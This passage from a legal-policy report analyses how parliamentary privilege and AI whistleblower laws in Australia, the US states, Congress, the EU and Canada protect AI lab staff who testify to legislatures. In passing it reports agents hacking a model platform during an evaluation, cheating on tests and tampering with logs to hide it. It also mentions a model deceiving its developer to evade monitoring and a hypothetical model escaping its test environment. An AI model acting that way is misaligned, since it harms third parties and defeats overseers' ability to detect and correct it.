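No federal law bars an employer from suing a congressional witness for breaking a confidentiality agreement or a non-disparagement clause. The witness would normally argue that the promise is unenforceable on public policy grounds. Judges then weigh the interest in enforcing contracts against the harm enforcement would do.

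The argument has worked for people who speak to government agencies. In EEOC v Astra USA (1996), a federal appeal court upheld an order that stopped a company from enforcing settlement terms in which employees promised not to help the federal agency that investigates job discrimination. A court would probably take a similar view of a promise never to answer questions from Congress. But the agency in that case was investigating possible violations of a law it enforced, while a congressional hearing may concern conduct that no law forbids, as is often the case with AI safety incidents.

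California's privilege for legislative and court proceedings may help too, although its courts do not always apply it to contract claims. In Wentland v Wass (2005), a state appeal court allowed a contract claim over accusations in a court filing because the person who made them had specifically promised not to. In Vivian v Labrucherie (2013), another panel stopped a contract claim against a woman who had spoken to investigators about a sheriff's deputy. The courts ask whether protecting the speaker in that case would serve the purpose of the privilege. An engineer would have a good argument that it would, but the outcome would be uncertain.

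A California statute voids some of these promises if they were made in 2019 or later. An agreement cannot waive a person's right to testify in a legislative proceeding about the other party's alleged crimes or sexual harassment, if the legislature has summoned her or requested her attendance in writing. Wynn-Williams's agreement was made little more than a year too early to be covered. The statute also does not cover safety incidents that involve no crime. It is still a useful model, because it expressly covers legislative testimony and does not require a subpoena. A legislature that wanted to protect lab witnesses could add safety incidents to the subjects such a statute covers.

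Arbitration weakens all these arguments because an arbitrator would usually rule on them first. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and an ordinary mistake about public policy may not be enough. The process can also be slow. An emergency arbitrator restricted Wynn-Williams's speech within five days of Meta's application, and the restriction was still in force almost 21 months later without a final decision.

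### What Australian law would have changed

If Wynn-Williams had worked for Meta in Australia, testified to an Australian Senate committee and faced arbitration there, her evidence would have had absolute privilege. Section 16(3) would have prevented anyone in a court or tribunal from using it to prove that she had broken the agreement. If the section also bound the arbitrator, Meta could not have used her testimony to claim the US$50,000.

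It is unsettled whether a private arbitrator is a tribunal under the 1987 Act. The Australian Government Solicitor doubts it, but the Australian Parliament's manual suggests that arbitrators who can take sworn evidence appear to count. The manual's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since otherwise any employer could avoid section 16 by putting an arbitration clause in its contracts.

A witness would have some protection even if the manual were wrong. An employer that wins an arbitration award against her normally needs a court to enforce it, and section 16(3) plainly binds courts. She could ask the court to refuse to enforce an award that punished her for giving evidence to Parliament, but she might have to go through the whole arbitration first.

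Australian law would also have made it easier for her to prepare. The Act covers preparing a document for a committee, and its general wording should cover a conversation with the committee's secretary about her planned evidence. An arbitrator could not safely have banned all informal contact with legislators, as Gowen seemed to do. Her position would have been less certain if she had spoken informally to a senator who was not holding an inquiry.

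In Australia, a threat to claim US$50,000 from Wynn-Williams if she testified could have been a contempt of the Senate and a crime under section 12. But Meta began its arbitration before the hearing and said it wanted to stop the book, so it might have escaped a finding of contempt, as the hospital that penalised Dr Philip Nitschke did.

The Australian rule would not have protected the book, because publishing a memoir, promoting it at a festival and giving an interview about it are not part of proceedings in Parliament. Meta could have used the same severance agreement to seek the same ban on promotion. Nearly all the penalties Meta is known to have sought concern speech of this kind.

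Section 16(3) could even have hurt her case in court. Her American lawyers have filed her Senate testimony as an exhibit, and they cite the Senate's investigations as evidence that the public has an interest in hearing her. In Australia they could have proved that she testified, but not relied on what she said.

The Australian rule is therefore unlikely to help much if an AI researcher wants to write a book or speak at conferences. It suits someone who is willing to tell a committee what she knows and then say nothing more about it. That is a sacrifice, because one hearing may get little attention and her former employer can still criticise her in the press. Meta publicly accused Wynn-Williams of poor performance and false claims even though it had promised not to disparage her.

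### Witnesses outside Australia

Most staff of the big American labs work in the United States, so an Australian committee would probably hear them by video. According to the Australian Parliament's manual, Australian law cannot protect a witness in another country, and committees should warn such witnesses of this and should not summon them.

The advice against a summons makes sense for the witness as well as the committee. A summons from Canberra has no force in California. An engineer there who received one might think it met the exception in her confidentiality agreement for disclosures required by law, but her lab would reply that no law required her to answer. Kramer had a better excuse because he was in London when the Commons committee sent its order, yet the California court was still angry with him.

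Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tells an Australian Senate committee by video that her lab ignored warnings before one of its models broke into a government website. If the lab sued her in Sydney, section 16 of the 1987 Act would stop it from using her evidence. The lab would sue or begin arbitration in California instead, because American judges and arbitrators don't have to apply the Act.

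She might have some protection under California law. In Beroiz v Wahl (2000), a state appeal court applied California's privilege to statements made in connection with legal proceedings in Mexico. She could argue that the privilege also covers a foreign parliament's hearing, since the statute refers to "any" legislative proceeding. That might defeat a defamation claim, but the lab would be more likely to sue for breach of contract, and the privilege is a less reliable defence to contract claims, even when the proceedings are in California.

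The federal offences protect only proceedings before Congress, federal agencies and federal courts, so a lab that threatened her over a hearing in Canberra would not be tampering with a witness under American law. Section 12 of the 1987 Act might apply, but Australian police would find it very hard to investigate a dismissal in San Francisco.

An American engineer who disclosed proprietary material would be in more legal danger before an Australian committee than at home. American law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of law, but that immunity does not cover disclosures to Australian senators. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is also a federal crime. A prosecution over evidence to an allied parliament seems very unlikely, but a lab's lawyers could mention the offence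 in a letter, and an engineer without her own lawyer might well withdraw.

Flying to Canberra for the hearing would not solve these problems for an engineer who lives in California. Australian law would protect her while she was there, but her employer, her contract and her savings would still be in California. Where a witness lives can matter as much as where she testifies. Wynn-Williams lives in London, so Meta would probably need an English court to enforce an award against her. If the award punished her for evidence to a House of Commons committee, she could rely on article 9 and ask the court to refuse enforcement on public policy grounds. The engineer would have to make her argument to a court that is not bound by either Parliament.

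An employee of a lab's Australian subsidiary would be much safer. A claim under an Australian contract would normally go to an Australian court, which would have to apply section 16. Her equity could still be at risk if the American parent granted it under a separate agreement governed by American law. The parent might cancel her shares without suing, and she would then have to challenge that in the United States.

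A committee that wants to hear from staff in California should tell them about these risks before asking for details. If Congress is also investigating the incident, an engineer may be better off testifying there and letting the Australian senators read the transcript. The defamation privilege and the federal witness-tampering laws would protect her, and she would have a stronger argument that public policy overrides her contract, though her lab could still sue her for breaking it.

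## OpenAI staff before the US Senate, and the AI whistleblower laws

Former OpenAI insiders have testified to Congress about the company's safety practices without Australian-style immunity. They criticised OpenAI openly but revealed very little that it could have called a trade secret. Since they first testified, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, two of which include new whistleblower protections. Those protections help people who report to a regulator much more than people who testify to a legislature.

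### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 a Vox reporter described an agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. According to the passage Willison (2024) quoted, it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

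Parliamentary privilege would have been of little use against this threat, because OpenAI could cancel the equity without going to court. The secrecy of the agreement also made it harder for legislators to find witnesses, because a committee could not tell whether someone who declined to testify had nothing to report or had signed away her right to speak.

OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on social media, and the company removed the wording from its standard exit contract, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released most of them from their non-disparagement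 clauses, though Quartz noted an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Sarah Wynn-Williams had signed a mutual clause at Facebook.

OpenAI had given up its power to punish criticism, but former staff still had to keep its information confidential. A former engineer could now call the company reckless, but she might not be free to disclose the information behind that claim.

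In June 2024 a group of current and former lab employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted labs to tolerate criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They thought employees should be free to go to the public until such a channel existed.

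The signatories accepted that employees should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily, and that labs could expect their trade secrets to be protected. They did not mention legislatures as a place to take concerns, although one of them soon testified before the US Senate.

### What the witnesses told senators in 2024

That signatory was William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. On 17 September he appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

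In his most specific disclosure, Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that the company had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of rigorous testing. He added that the team responsible for controlling future AI systems no longer existed, and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources.

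*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) does not explain how the security weaknesses worked, when they existed or who was responsible for them. These omissions gave OpenAI little to sue over, and senators could see without the details that the company's public assurances deserved scrutiny. But a committee trying to find out whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses would have needed much more detail.

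Toner was more constrained. She had written that her time on the board taught her how fragile internal safeguards are when money is at stake. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, asked what she had in mind, adding that he respected the limits on what she could discuss. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) shows that she answered with two examples the press had already reported. In one, Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI.

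Senator Josh Hawley then asked Toner about her public claim that Altman had given OpenAI's board inaccurate information about its safety processes. Toner said she would elaborate as far as she could without breaching confidentiality obligations. She returned to the safety board and described some later developments, but did not say what Altman had told the directors or why it was wrong. Hawley moved on to Altman's testimony to the subcommittee, in which he had promised extensive testing and outside review. Toner replied that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, and that the real question was how much testing was enough.

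Hawley asked Toner, a former OpenAI director, whether the chief executive had misled the board about safety. She was one of very few people who could have given him a full answer, and we cannot know how much she left out. An Australian committee could have insisted on the full answer, in private if necessary, and absolute privilege would have covered it.

The witnesses wanted better protection for whistleblowers. Toner listed it among six basic policies that Congress should adopt, and Mitchell called for more support for whistleblowing. Saunders asked for legal protection for employees and a clear point of contact in government. He did not ask in his written testimony for immunity for the testimony itself.

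### Lab staff before legislatures since then

The insiders who drew the most attention in Congress in 2025 had worked at Meta, and AI models were not their main subject. Wynn-Williams testified in April. In September, two former researchers alleged that the company had suppressed findings about children's safety in virtual reality.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Senators from both parties demanded information from the company (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). On 30 September a Senate homeland security subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Altman declined an invitation to testify (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

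The detailed evidence about the break-in came from an outsider, Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and had spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. METR knew this because OpenAI had let it investigate, on terms that OpenAI set.

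One former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, did testify. He had left in 2024 without signing the exit agreement, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. According to Liu, he warned of a future in which companies put AI systems in charge of building other AI systems. Because he had been gone for two years by July 2026, he could not give a first-hand account of what OpenAI's staff had known during the attack.

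Nobody who worked at OpenAI during that summer's incidents appears to have testified to a legislature about them, except executives such as Jason Kwon, who apologised to the Australian committee. Saunders, Toner and Kokotajlo had left before they testified, and Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before the speaker of the New York City Council invited him. Anyone still at OpenAI will also have noticed that it recently dismissed three safety researchers.

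Former employees are therefore the most likely to testify, but current employees, who could lose their jobs for testifying, know the most about recent incidents. A useful law would have to protect both groups.

### What the whistleblower laws cover

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has its own bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The European Union has extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act, and Australia relies on its Corporations Act.

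| Law | Who is protected | What they can disclose | Whether a legislature can receive it | Contracts that forbid disclosure | What a punished employee can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and general labour law | Staff who handle the most serious risks; all employees for violations of law | Catastrophic risks; violations | For violations, a public body holding a hearing; for risks, no legislature is named | Labs may not use them to block protected disclosures | Damages, an injunction, legal fees |
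| New York: general labour law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations; substantial and specific dangers to the public | Congress, state legislatures and local councils | Not mentioned | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, punitive damages |
| Illinois: SB 315 and general whistleblower law | As in California | Catastrophic risks; violations; substantial and specific dangers | Probably, if it is investigating | As in California | Mainly reinstatement and lost pay, under the general law |
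| US federal bill, not yet law | Employees and contractors, present and former | Federal violations; neglected dangers; security lapses | Any member or committee of Congress | Cannot waive the protection or force arbitration | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers | Breaches of the AI Act | Only indirectly, as a public disclosure | Cannot waive the protection | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
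| Australia: Corporations Act | Employees, officers and suppliers, present and former, and their relatives | Misconduct; dangers to the public | Members of any Australian parliament, on strict conditions | Unenforceable over a protected disclosure | Compensation, reinstatement, exemplary damages |

### California

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, the only publicly known companies in this group were OpenAI and xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The new section would not protect an engineer at a lab that builds strong models below that threshold.

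The section protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). This might include everyone who works on a lab's security, or only a small safety team. It does not include contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to the California State Assembly.

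A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that, so an OpenAI employee would have had to argue that it revealed a risk of something much worse.

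The employee would do better to identify a law that OpenAI may have broken. California's general whistleblower section protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, including in evidence to a public body holding a hearing. After the Hugging Face attack, a legal group sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken the state's computer-access law. The company called the claim completely without merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, said that AI agents raise difficult questions for criminal laws that depend on human intent. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI broke the law, so she does not have to resolve those questions.

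SB 53 also gives her more violations to report. Labs must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents that tampered with logs might qualify, so an engineer could report her lab's failure to report them as a violation. The largest labs must also follow the safety framework they publish. If Saunders were still at OpenAI, he could now report any gap between its security and its published promises as a breach of the law.

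When a danger breaks no law, the new section protects disclosures only to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. The state legislature is not on the list. Congress might count as a federal authority, but the section does not define the term. A foreign parliament plainly does not count.

The ban on restrictive contracts has the same limits. A lab may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but the agreement could apparently still forbid her to tell a state senator about the same risk. The section also doesn't mention former employees, although most of the insiders who testify have already left.

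The remedies are stronger. An employee must show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the lab to stop punishing her while the case continues. It must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees, and it cannot suspend the order during an appeal. These rules would help an engineer whose lab claims it dismissed her for poor performance. The state's own penalty is at most US$10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI considers far too small to deter a company with revenue above US$500 million.

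### New York and Illinois

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have protected AI whistleblowers, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no section protecting them. Any member of the public, including a lab employee, can report a critical safety incident to the state, but the Act itself would not protect the employee's job.

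New York's older labour law fills the gap well. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* expressly covers information given to Congress, a state legislature, an elected local body, or any of their members or employees, so it would cover testimony to the New York City Council. It protects former employees and individual contractors, and it applies to disclosures about a substantial and specific danger to the public even if nobody broke a law.

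The law also distinguishes between testifying and approaching a politician unprompted. An engineer who writes to a senator on her own initiative must normally raise the problem with a supervisor first and allow time to correct it. She can skip this step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent or she reasonably expects the lab to destroy evidence. The requirement does not apply if she gives evidence to a body holding a hearing. This is sensible because a committee that invites a witness has already decided that the subject deserves public attention.

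A punished employee can win her job back, lost pay and, in serious cases, punitive damages. The law also covers actions that harm a former employee's current or future employment, so it would apply if a lab warned other labs against hiring her. But it does not mention confidentiality agreements. If the lab sued her for breach of contract, she would have to persuade a court that the lawsuit was a reprisal. She would also need a connection with New York, and many lab staff work in California.

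The Illinois General Assembly copied California's new section almost word for word in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, including the narrow group of covered employees. It left out California's rules on the burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees, and the Act provides that violations create no private right to sue. An employee would therefore have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which protects disclosures to a public body conducting an investigation, probably including a committee of the state legislature.

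SB 315 also adds a sentence to the general law that bars employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses in good faith a violation of the new AI Act. This could be the broadest protection in any of these statutes because, unlike neighbouring provisions, it does not specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it protects an engineer who tells a journalist or an Australian Senate committee that her lab failed to report an incident. A court might instead assume that legislators meant to cover only the usual recipients. Even on the literal reading, the sentence does not give her immunity from a trade secret claim.

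Neither state's law gives legislators much access to the incident reports themselves. Both states exempt the reports from freedom of information requests. Their agencies must send the legislature an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. The Illinois authorities may also pass on individual reports, but must first weigh any risk to trade secrets and security. A committee will still need a witness to find out promptly what happened at a particular lab.

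### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fit Saunders's evidence better than any of the state laws. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It names any member or committee of Congress as a recipient of disclosures, and would protect people who testify in a congressional investigation. They could disclose a security lapse that might allow someone to steal an advanced AI system, which is what Saunders described. They could also disclose a lab's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the lab had broken no law.

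The bill covers former employees and contractors, and forbids blacklisting as well as dismissal. A person who suffered a reprisal would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. She could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first, as Meta used an arbitration clause to restrict Wynn-Williams within days.

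Even so, the bill would not give witnesses the Australian immunity. It protects only a "lawful act", and a lab could argue that breaking a confidentiality agreement or copying files was not lawful. It would stop a lab from punishing a witness at work, but it does not expressly bar a lawsuit over what she revealed. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill leaves out both employees who report violations of state AI law and evaluators whom labs hire to test models. Someone like Painter could lose access to a lab's systems after testifying and have no claim.

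Twenty-two organisations have backed the bill, and Grassley has argued that labs' severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from coming forward, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But the bill was still with the Senate's labour committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and does not appear to have moved since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

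### The European directive

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The people it covers include contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants, and it also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of the report. If an employer harms someone who has made a protected report, the court presumes the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise.

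The directive comes closer to the Australian immunity than the American laws do. A person who follows its rules is not liable for defamation, breach of confidence or disclosing a trade secret, as long as she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right. That rule would have helped someone in Richard Boyle's position with documents he was entitled to see, but it might not cover secret recordings, which can be crimes in themselves.

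The rules, however, direct whistleblowers to their employers and to official authorities. The directive protects reports to "relevant" EU institutions, and an employee could argue that this includes the European Parliament, but the provision seems to be meant for bodies that investigate or enforce the law. Unless that argument succeeds, a person who testifies in public must meet the conditions for a public disclosure. Usually she must first have reported to an authority and received no adequate response within three months, or in some cases six. She can skip this step if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger, or that the authority would not deal with the matter properly.

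The disclosure must also concern a breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats the Act's purpose. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, so an employee can often cite a failure to report as the breach. This requirement would be harder to meet if the lab reported the incident promptly but handled it badly.

### The Australian Corporations Act

Australia has no separate law for AI whistleblowers. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. Independent members of parliament introduced a bill in 2025 to create a whistleblower protection authority for all sectors, but it does not appear to have passed.

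Lab staff therefore depend on the Corporations Act, which covers foreign corporations as well as Australian companies. It protects current and former employees, suppliers and their staff, and the relatives of any of them. They can disclose misconduct or an "improper state of affairs", including a danger to the public, even if no law has been broken. Ordinarily they can disclose it only to the company's senior managers or auditors, a lawyer, or a regulator such as the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC).

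Staff can go to a member of parliament or a journalist only in two situations. The first is a public interest disclosure. An engineer must first report to a regulator, not just to her managers, and wait at least 90 days. She must also have no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is dealing with the problem. She must then notify the regulator in writing that she intends to go further, and reveal no more than the recipient needs to know. The second is an emergency disclosure, which has no waiting period but requires a substantial and imminent danger to health, safety or the environment. She must still have reported to the regulator and given notice.

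These conditions are poorly suited to AI incidents. ASIC regulates companies and financial services, and has no particular expertise in working out why a model escaped its test environment. An engineer who reported the Medicare incident to ASIC at the end of June 2026 could not have made a public interest disclosure to a senator until late September. She probably could not have used the emergency route either, because the incident was over.

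An engineer who gives evidence to an Australian committee is immune whether or not she meets these conditions. But she may want to use both schemes, because under the Corporations Act she can claim compensation for a dismissal and may get her job back, which privilege does not offer. Once she produces some evidence of a reprisal, the employer has to disprove her claim.

The penalties are also much larger than the A$82,500 fine for a company that punishes a committee witness. The maximum civil penalty for a company that victimises a whistleblower under the Corporations Act is 50,000 penalty units, or A$16.5 million at A$330 a unit, and it can be higher for a large business. In 2025, in a case brought by a regulator, the Federal Court ordered the coal company TerraCom to pay A$7.5 million over its treatment of a whistleblower.

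An engineer in Sydney should therefore consider reporting to ASIC before she testifies. Her report would not be part of proceedings in Parliament, so if the lab dismissed her, her lawyers could show it to a court without breaching section 16 of the 1987 Act. The lab would be unlikely to argue that it dismissed her for her testimony instead, because that would be admitting to a crime.

### The American trade secret immunity

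An employee who is protected from dismissal may still be sued for disclosing the information. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her limited immunity (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). She is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

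Public testimony fails this test because it is not given in confidence. An engineer who explained a lab's training method at a televised hearing would have no immunity under the section, however important the explanation was. A private statement to a senator or the committee's lawyers would probably qualify, although the section does not define "official". If a senator later read the engineer's statement aloud, the Speech or Debate Clause would protect the senator, and the engineer would still have made her disclosure in confidence. A witness who wants the immunity should therefore keep technical details out of her public evidence, as Saunders did.

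The immunity does not cover disclosures to a foreign parliament. The section allows a person to reach an official "indirectly", for example through an intermediary, but that official must be American. An engineer in San Francisco could safely show a secret to her lawyer and ask what she may tell the Australian Senate, but the immunity would not apply if the lawyer then passed the secret to the Senate.

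The hardest case is an incident that broke no law. The engineer needs only to suspect a violation, and the new state laws help her by making it a violation to leave an incident unreported or to make a misleading safety statement. But if the lab took a foolish risk and reported the incident properly, she has no suspected violation to report, and the section requires one. The word "solely" creates another problem. Congress often invites witnesses because it is considering new legislation, as it did in 2024, and a witness who wants to persuade senators to regulate AI is not solely reporting a violation.

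The immunity also applies only to trade secret law, so it does not stop a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement. It does not excuse unlawful access to the material either.

Even a person who meets every condition may have to prove it in court. In Unum Group v Loftus (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He relied on the new immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the claim at the outset, because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he planned to use them. The judge also ordered him to hand the documents over.

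## What another legislature would have to adopt

A legislature that copied only section 16 of the 1987 Act would protect lab staff from lawsuits over what they told a committee. A lab could still dismiss them, and a foreign court could ignore the law. The table compares what a witness got in each of the eight cases, with New Zealand and Britain in separate rows because their laws differ.

| Case | Immunity from suit | Evidence kept out of court | Precedence over secrecy laws and contracts | Remedy for reprisals | Confidentiality | Reach abroad |
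|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy trials and the 1987 Act | Yes, through article 9 | Almost entirely | The Act is silent | Criminal offence, no compensation | Courts may not admit unpublished in camera evidence | None |
| Senate reprisal cases | Unsettled for people who only inform a senator | Yes, which can hurt a dismissed witness | Not at issue | Contempt findings without penalties | Not at issue | None |
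| National Crime Authority dispute | Government conceded that prosecution was unlikely | As in the 1987 Act | Secrecy laws: usually. Contracts: probably | Offence apparently never used | Committee decides, and may publish later | None |
| New Zealand | Yes | Yes, including to prove liability | Probably | Contempt fine of up to NZ$1,000 | As in Australia | None |
| Britain | Yes | Mostly, through judges' rulings | Probably | Offence, with compensation after a conviction | Committee decides | None |
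| Facebook papers | Probably, in Britain | In Britain | Not in California | None for Kramer | Committee published the papers | California court pursued him |
| Wynn-Williams | Defamation claims only | No | Unsettled | Narrow federal offences | Public hearing | Award followed her to Britain |
| OpenAI witnesses | Defamation claims only | No | Unsettled, so witnesses held back | Little, if no law was broken | Public hearing | Not tested |
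| AI whistleblower laws | In the EU, on conditions | No | Partly | Often reinstatement or lost pay | US trade secret immunity requires confidence | Very little |

To see how these protections fit together, suppose an engineer works in the Sydney office of an American lab. In March she learns that an unreleased model left its test environment and opened files on a supplier's server, and that managers decided to tell nobody. She has signed a confidentiality agreement with the lab's Australian subsidiary and holds equity in its American parent.

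### What a statute can supply

An ordinary statute could give this engineer most of what she needs. Britain, New Zealand and Australia already have article 9, which gives her immunity from suit, and their parliaments can add rules about evidence, contracts and dismissal. A country without article 9 would have to enact the immunity itself, and its constitution might limit that immunity.

In most of Europe, a manager accused by a witness could argue that her immunity denied him access to a court. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that argument in A v United Kingdom (2002), but the speaker in that case was a member of parliament. A government defending the same immunity for witnesses would have to show that committees need it.

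A House can usually set rules for closed hearings and rights of reply quickly, through its standing orders. It can change them just as quickly, so a statute would better protect a witness who relies on a promise of secrecy. Remedies for dismissal may require another legislature to act. In Canada, the provinces regulate most private employment, so the federal Parliament could make it a crime to punish a witness but would find it harder to have her reinstated.

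### Canada

Canadian witnesses have much the same immunity as Australian ones. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Guide for Witnesses Appearing before House of Commons Committees*, they have the same freedom of speech and protection from lawsuits as members, but lose that immunity if they repeat their evidence in public elsewhere.

In *Gagliano v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2005), Canada's Federal Court applied this protection to cross-examination. A commission of inquiry was investigating a government sponsorship programme, and Alfonso Gagliano wanted to question another witness, Charles Guité, about apparent contradictions between Guité's evidence to the commission and his evidence to a Commons committee. The commission refused, and the court upheld the refusal. The judge thought witnesses would speak less openly to committees if lawyers could use their words to discredit them,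 even in an inquiry that could not convict anyone.

Canada's Supreme Court declined to make article 9 part of the Constitution, so a Canadian judge later asked whether the protection was necessary for Parliament to function. New Zealand's Supreme Court used a similar test in the Leigh case and gave an official only qualified privilege. A necessity test can protect a witness well, but she has to trust a later judge to agree that the protection was necessary.

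The Canadian House of Commons can also waive the privilege in exceptional circumstances. It refused to waive it for Guité, but a British parliamentary official told a Canadian committee that it had agreed in other cases, according to openparliament.ca. The official found this surprising, because the British Parliament considers that it cannot waive article 9. If an engineer testified in Ottawa, a later majority in the House could give up her protection.

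*Submission No 10* (House of Commons of Canada, 2017) explains that, under section 18 of the Constitution Act, 1867, a Canadian Act may not give Parliament greater privileges than the British House of Commons has when the Act passes. Most of Australia's section 16 would probably fall within that limit, because the Privy Council has said that section 16(3) states the true principle. But British courts sometimes use committee evidence when they review government decisions, so a complete ban on using it in court might exceed the limit. Section 18 should not affect new employment rights for witnesses, because those rights would not be a parliamentary privilege.

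Canadian practice on reprisals depends heavily on whether the House is willing to act. When the national police began disciplinary proceedings against an official who had misled a committee, the Speaker asserted the House's privilege in a letter and the proceedings stopped. In a case described on openparliament.ca, the Federal Court barred the use of a witness's testimony in internal police discipline, but found that it had no jurisdiction over a criminal investigation. A private lab might be less likely than the police to heed a letter from the Speaker.

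A witness can also have cause to complain when the committee that heard her is no longer sitting. In a case reported in the House of Commons of Canada's *Selected Decisions of Speaker John Fraser 1986*, a Mrs Eckstein had faced a threat of legal action on behalf of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation over her evidence to a subcommittee. A member raised the matter in the House because the subcommittee had finished its work several months earlier. A lab could similarly wait for a recess or an election before acting against a witness.

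### The European Parliament

The European Parliament offers witnesses more secrecy than Australia does, but no comparable immunity. According to a study for the Parliament, its members have absolute immunity for opinions they express while performing their duties. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Detailed provisions governing the exercise of the European Parliament's right of inquiry* (1995), which still governs its committees of inquiry, gives witnesses no equivalent immunity.

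It does give them a right to testify in camera, whereas an Australian witness can only ask to. The committee cannot publish secret or confidential material, or information that names people. This would protect a lab's training methods well, but it might also protect the manager who decided to hide an incident, because the committee's report could not name him.

These committees are also limited to investigating alleged breaches of EU law, or maladministration in applying it, by EU institutions, national authorities, or people whom EU law empowers to implement it. A committee could ask whether a regulator had failed to enforce the AI Act against a lab, but it could not easily investigate the lab itself. It must also avoid matters before a court.

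Antoine Deltour, a former auditor at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), had revealed secret tax rulings that Luxembourg gave to multinational companies. He testified to a special committee of the European Parliament on 1 June 2015. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary special committee could have done with more resources, says Deltour* (2015) reports that he said the committee's existence justified the risks he had taken, but regretted that it was not a full committee of inquiry, which could have demanded documents.

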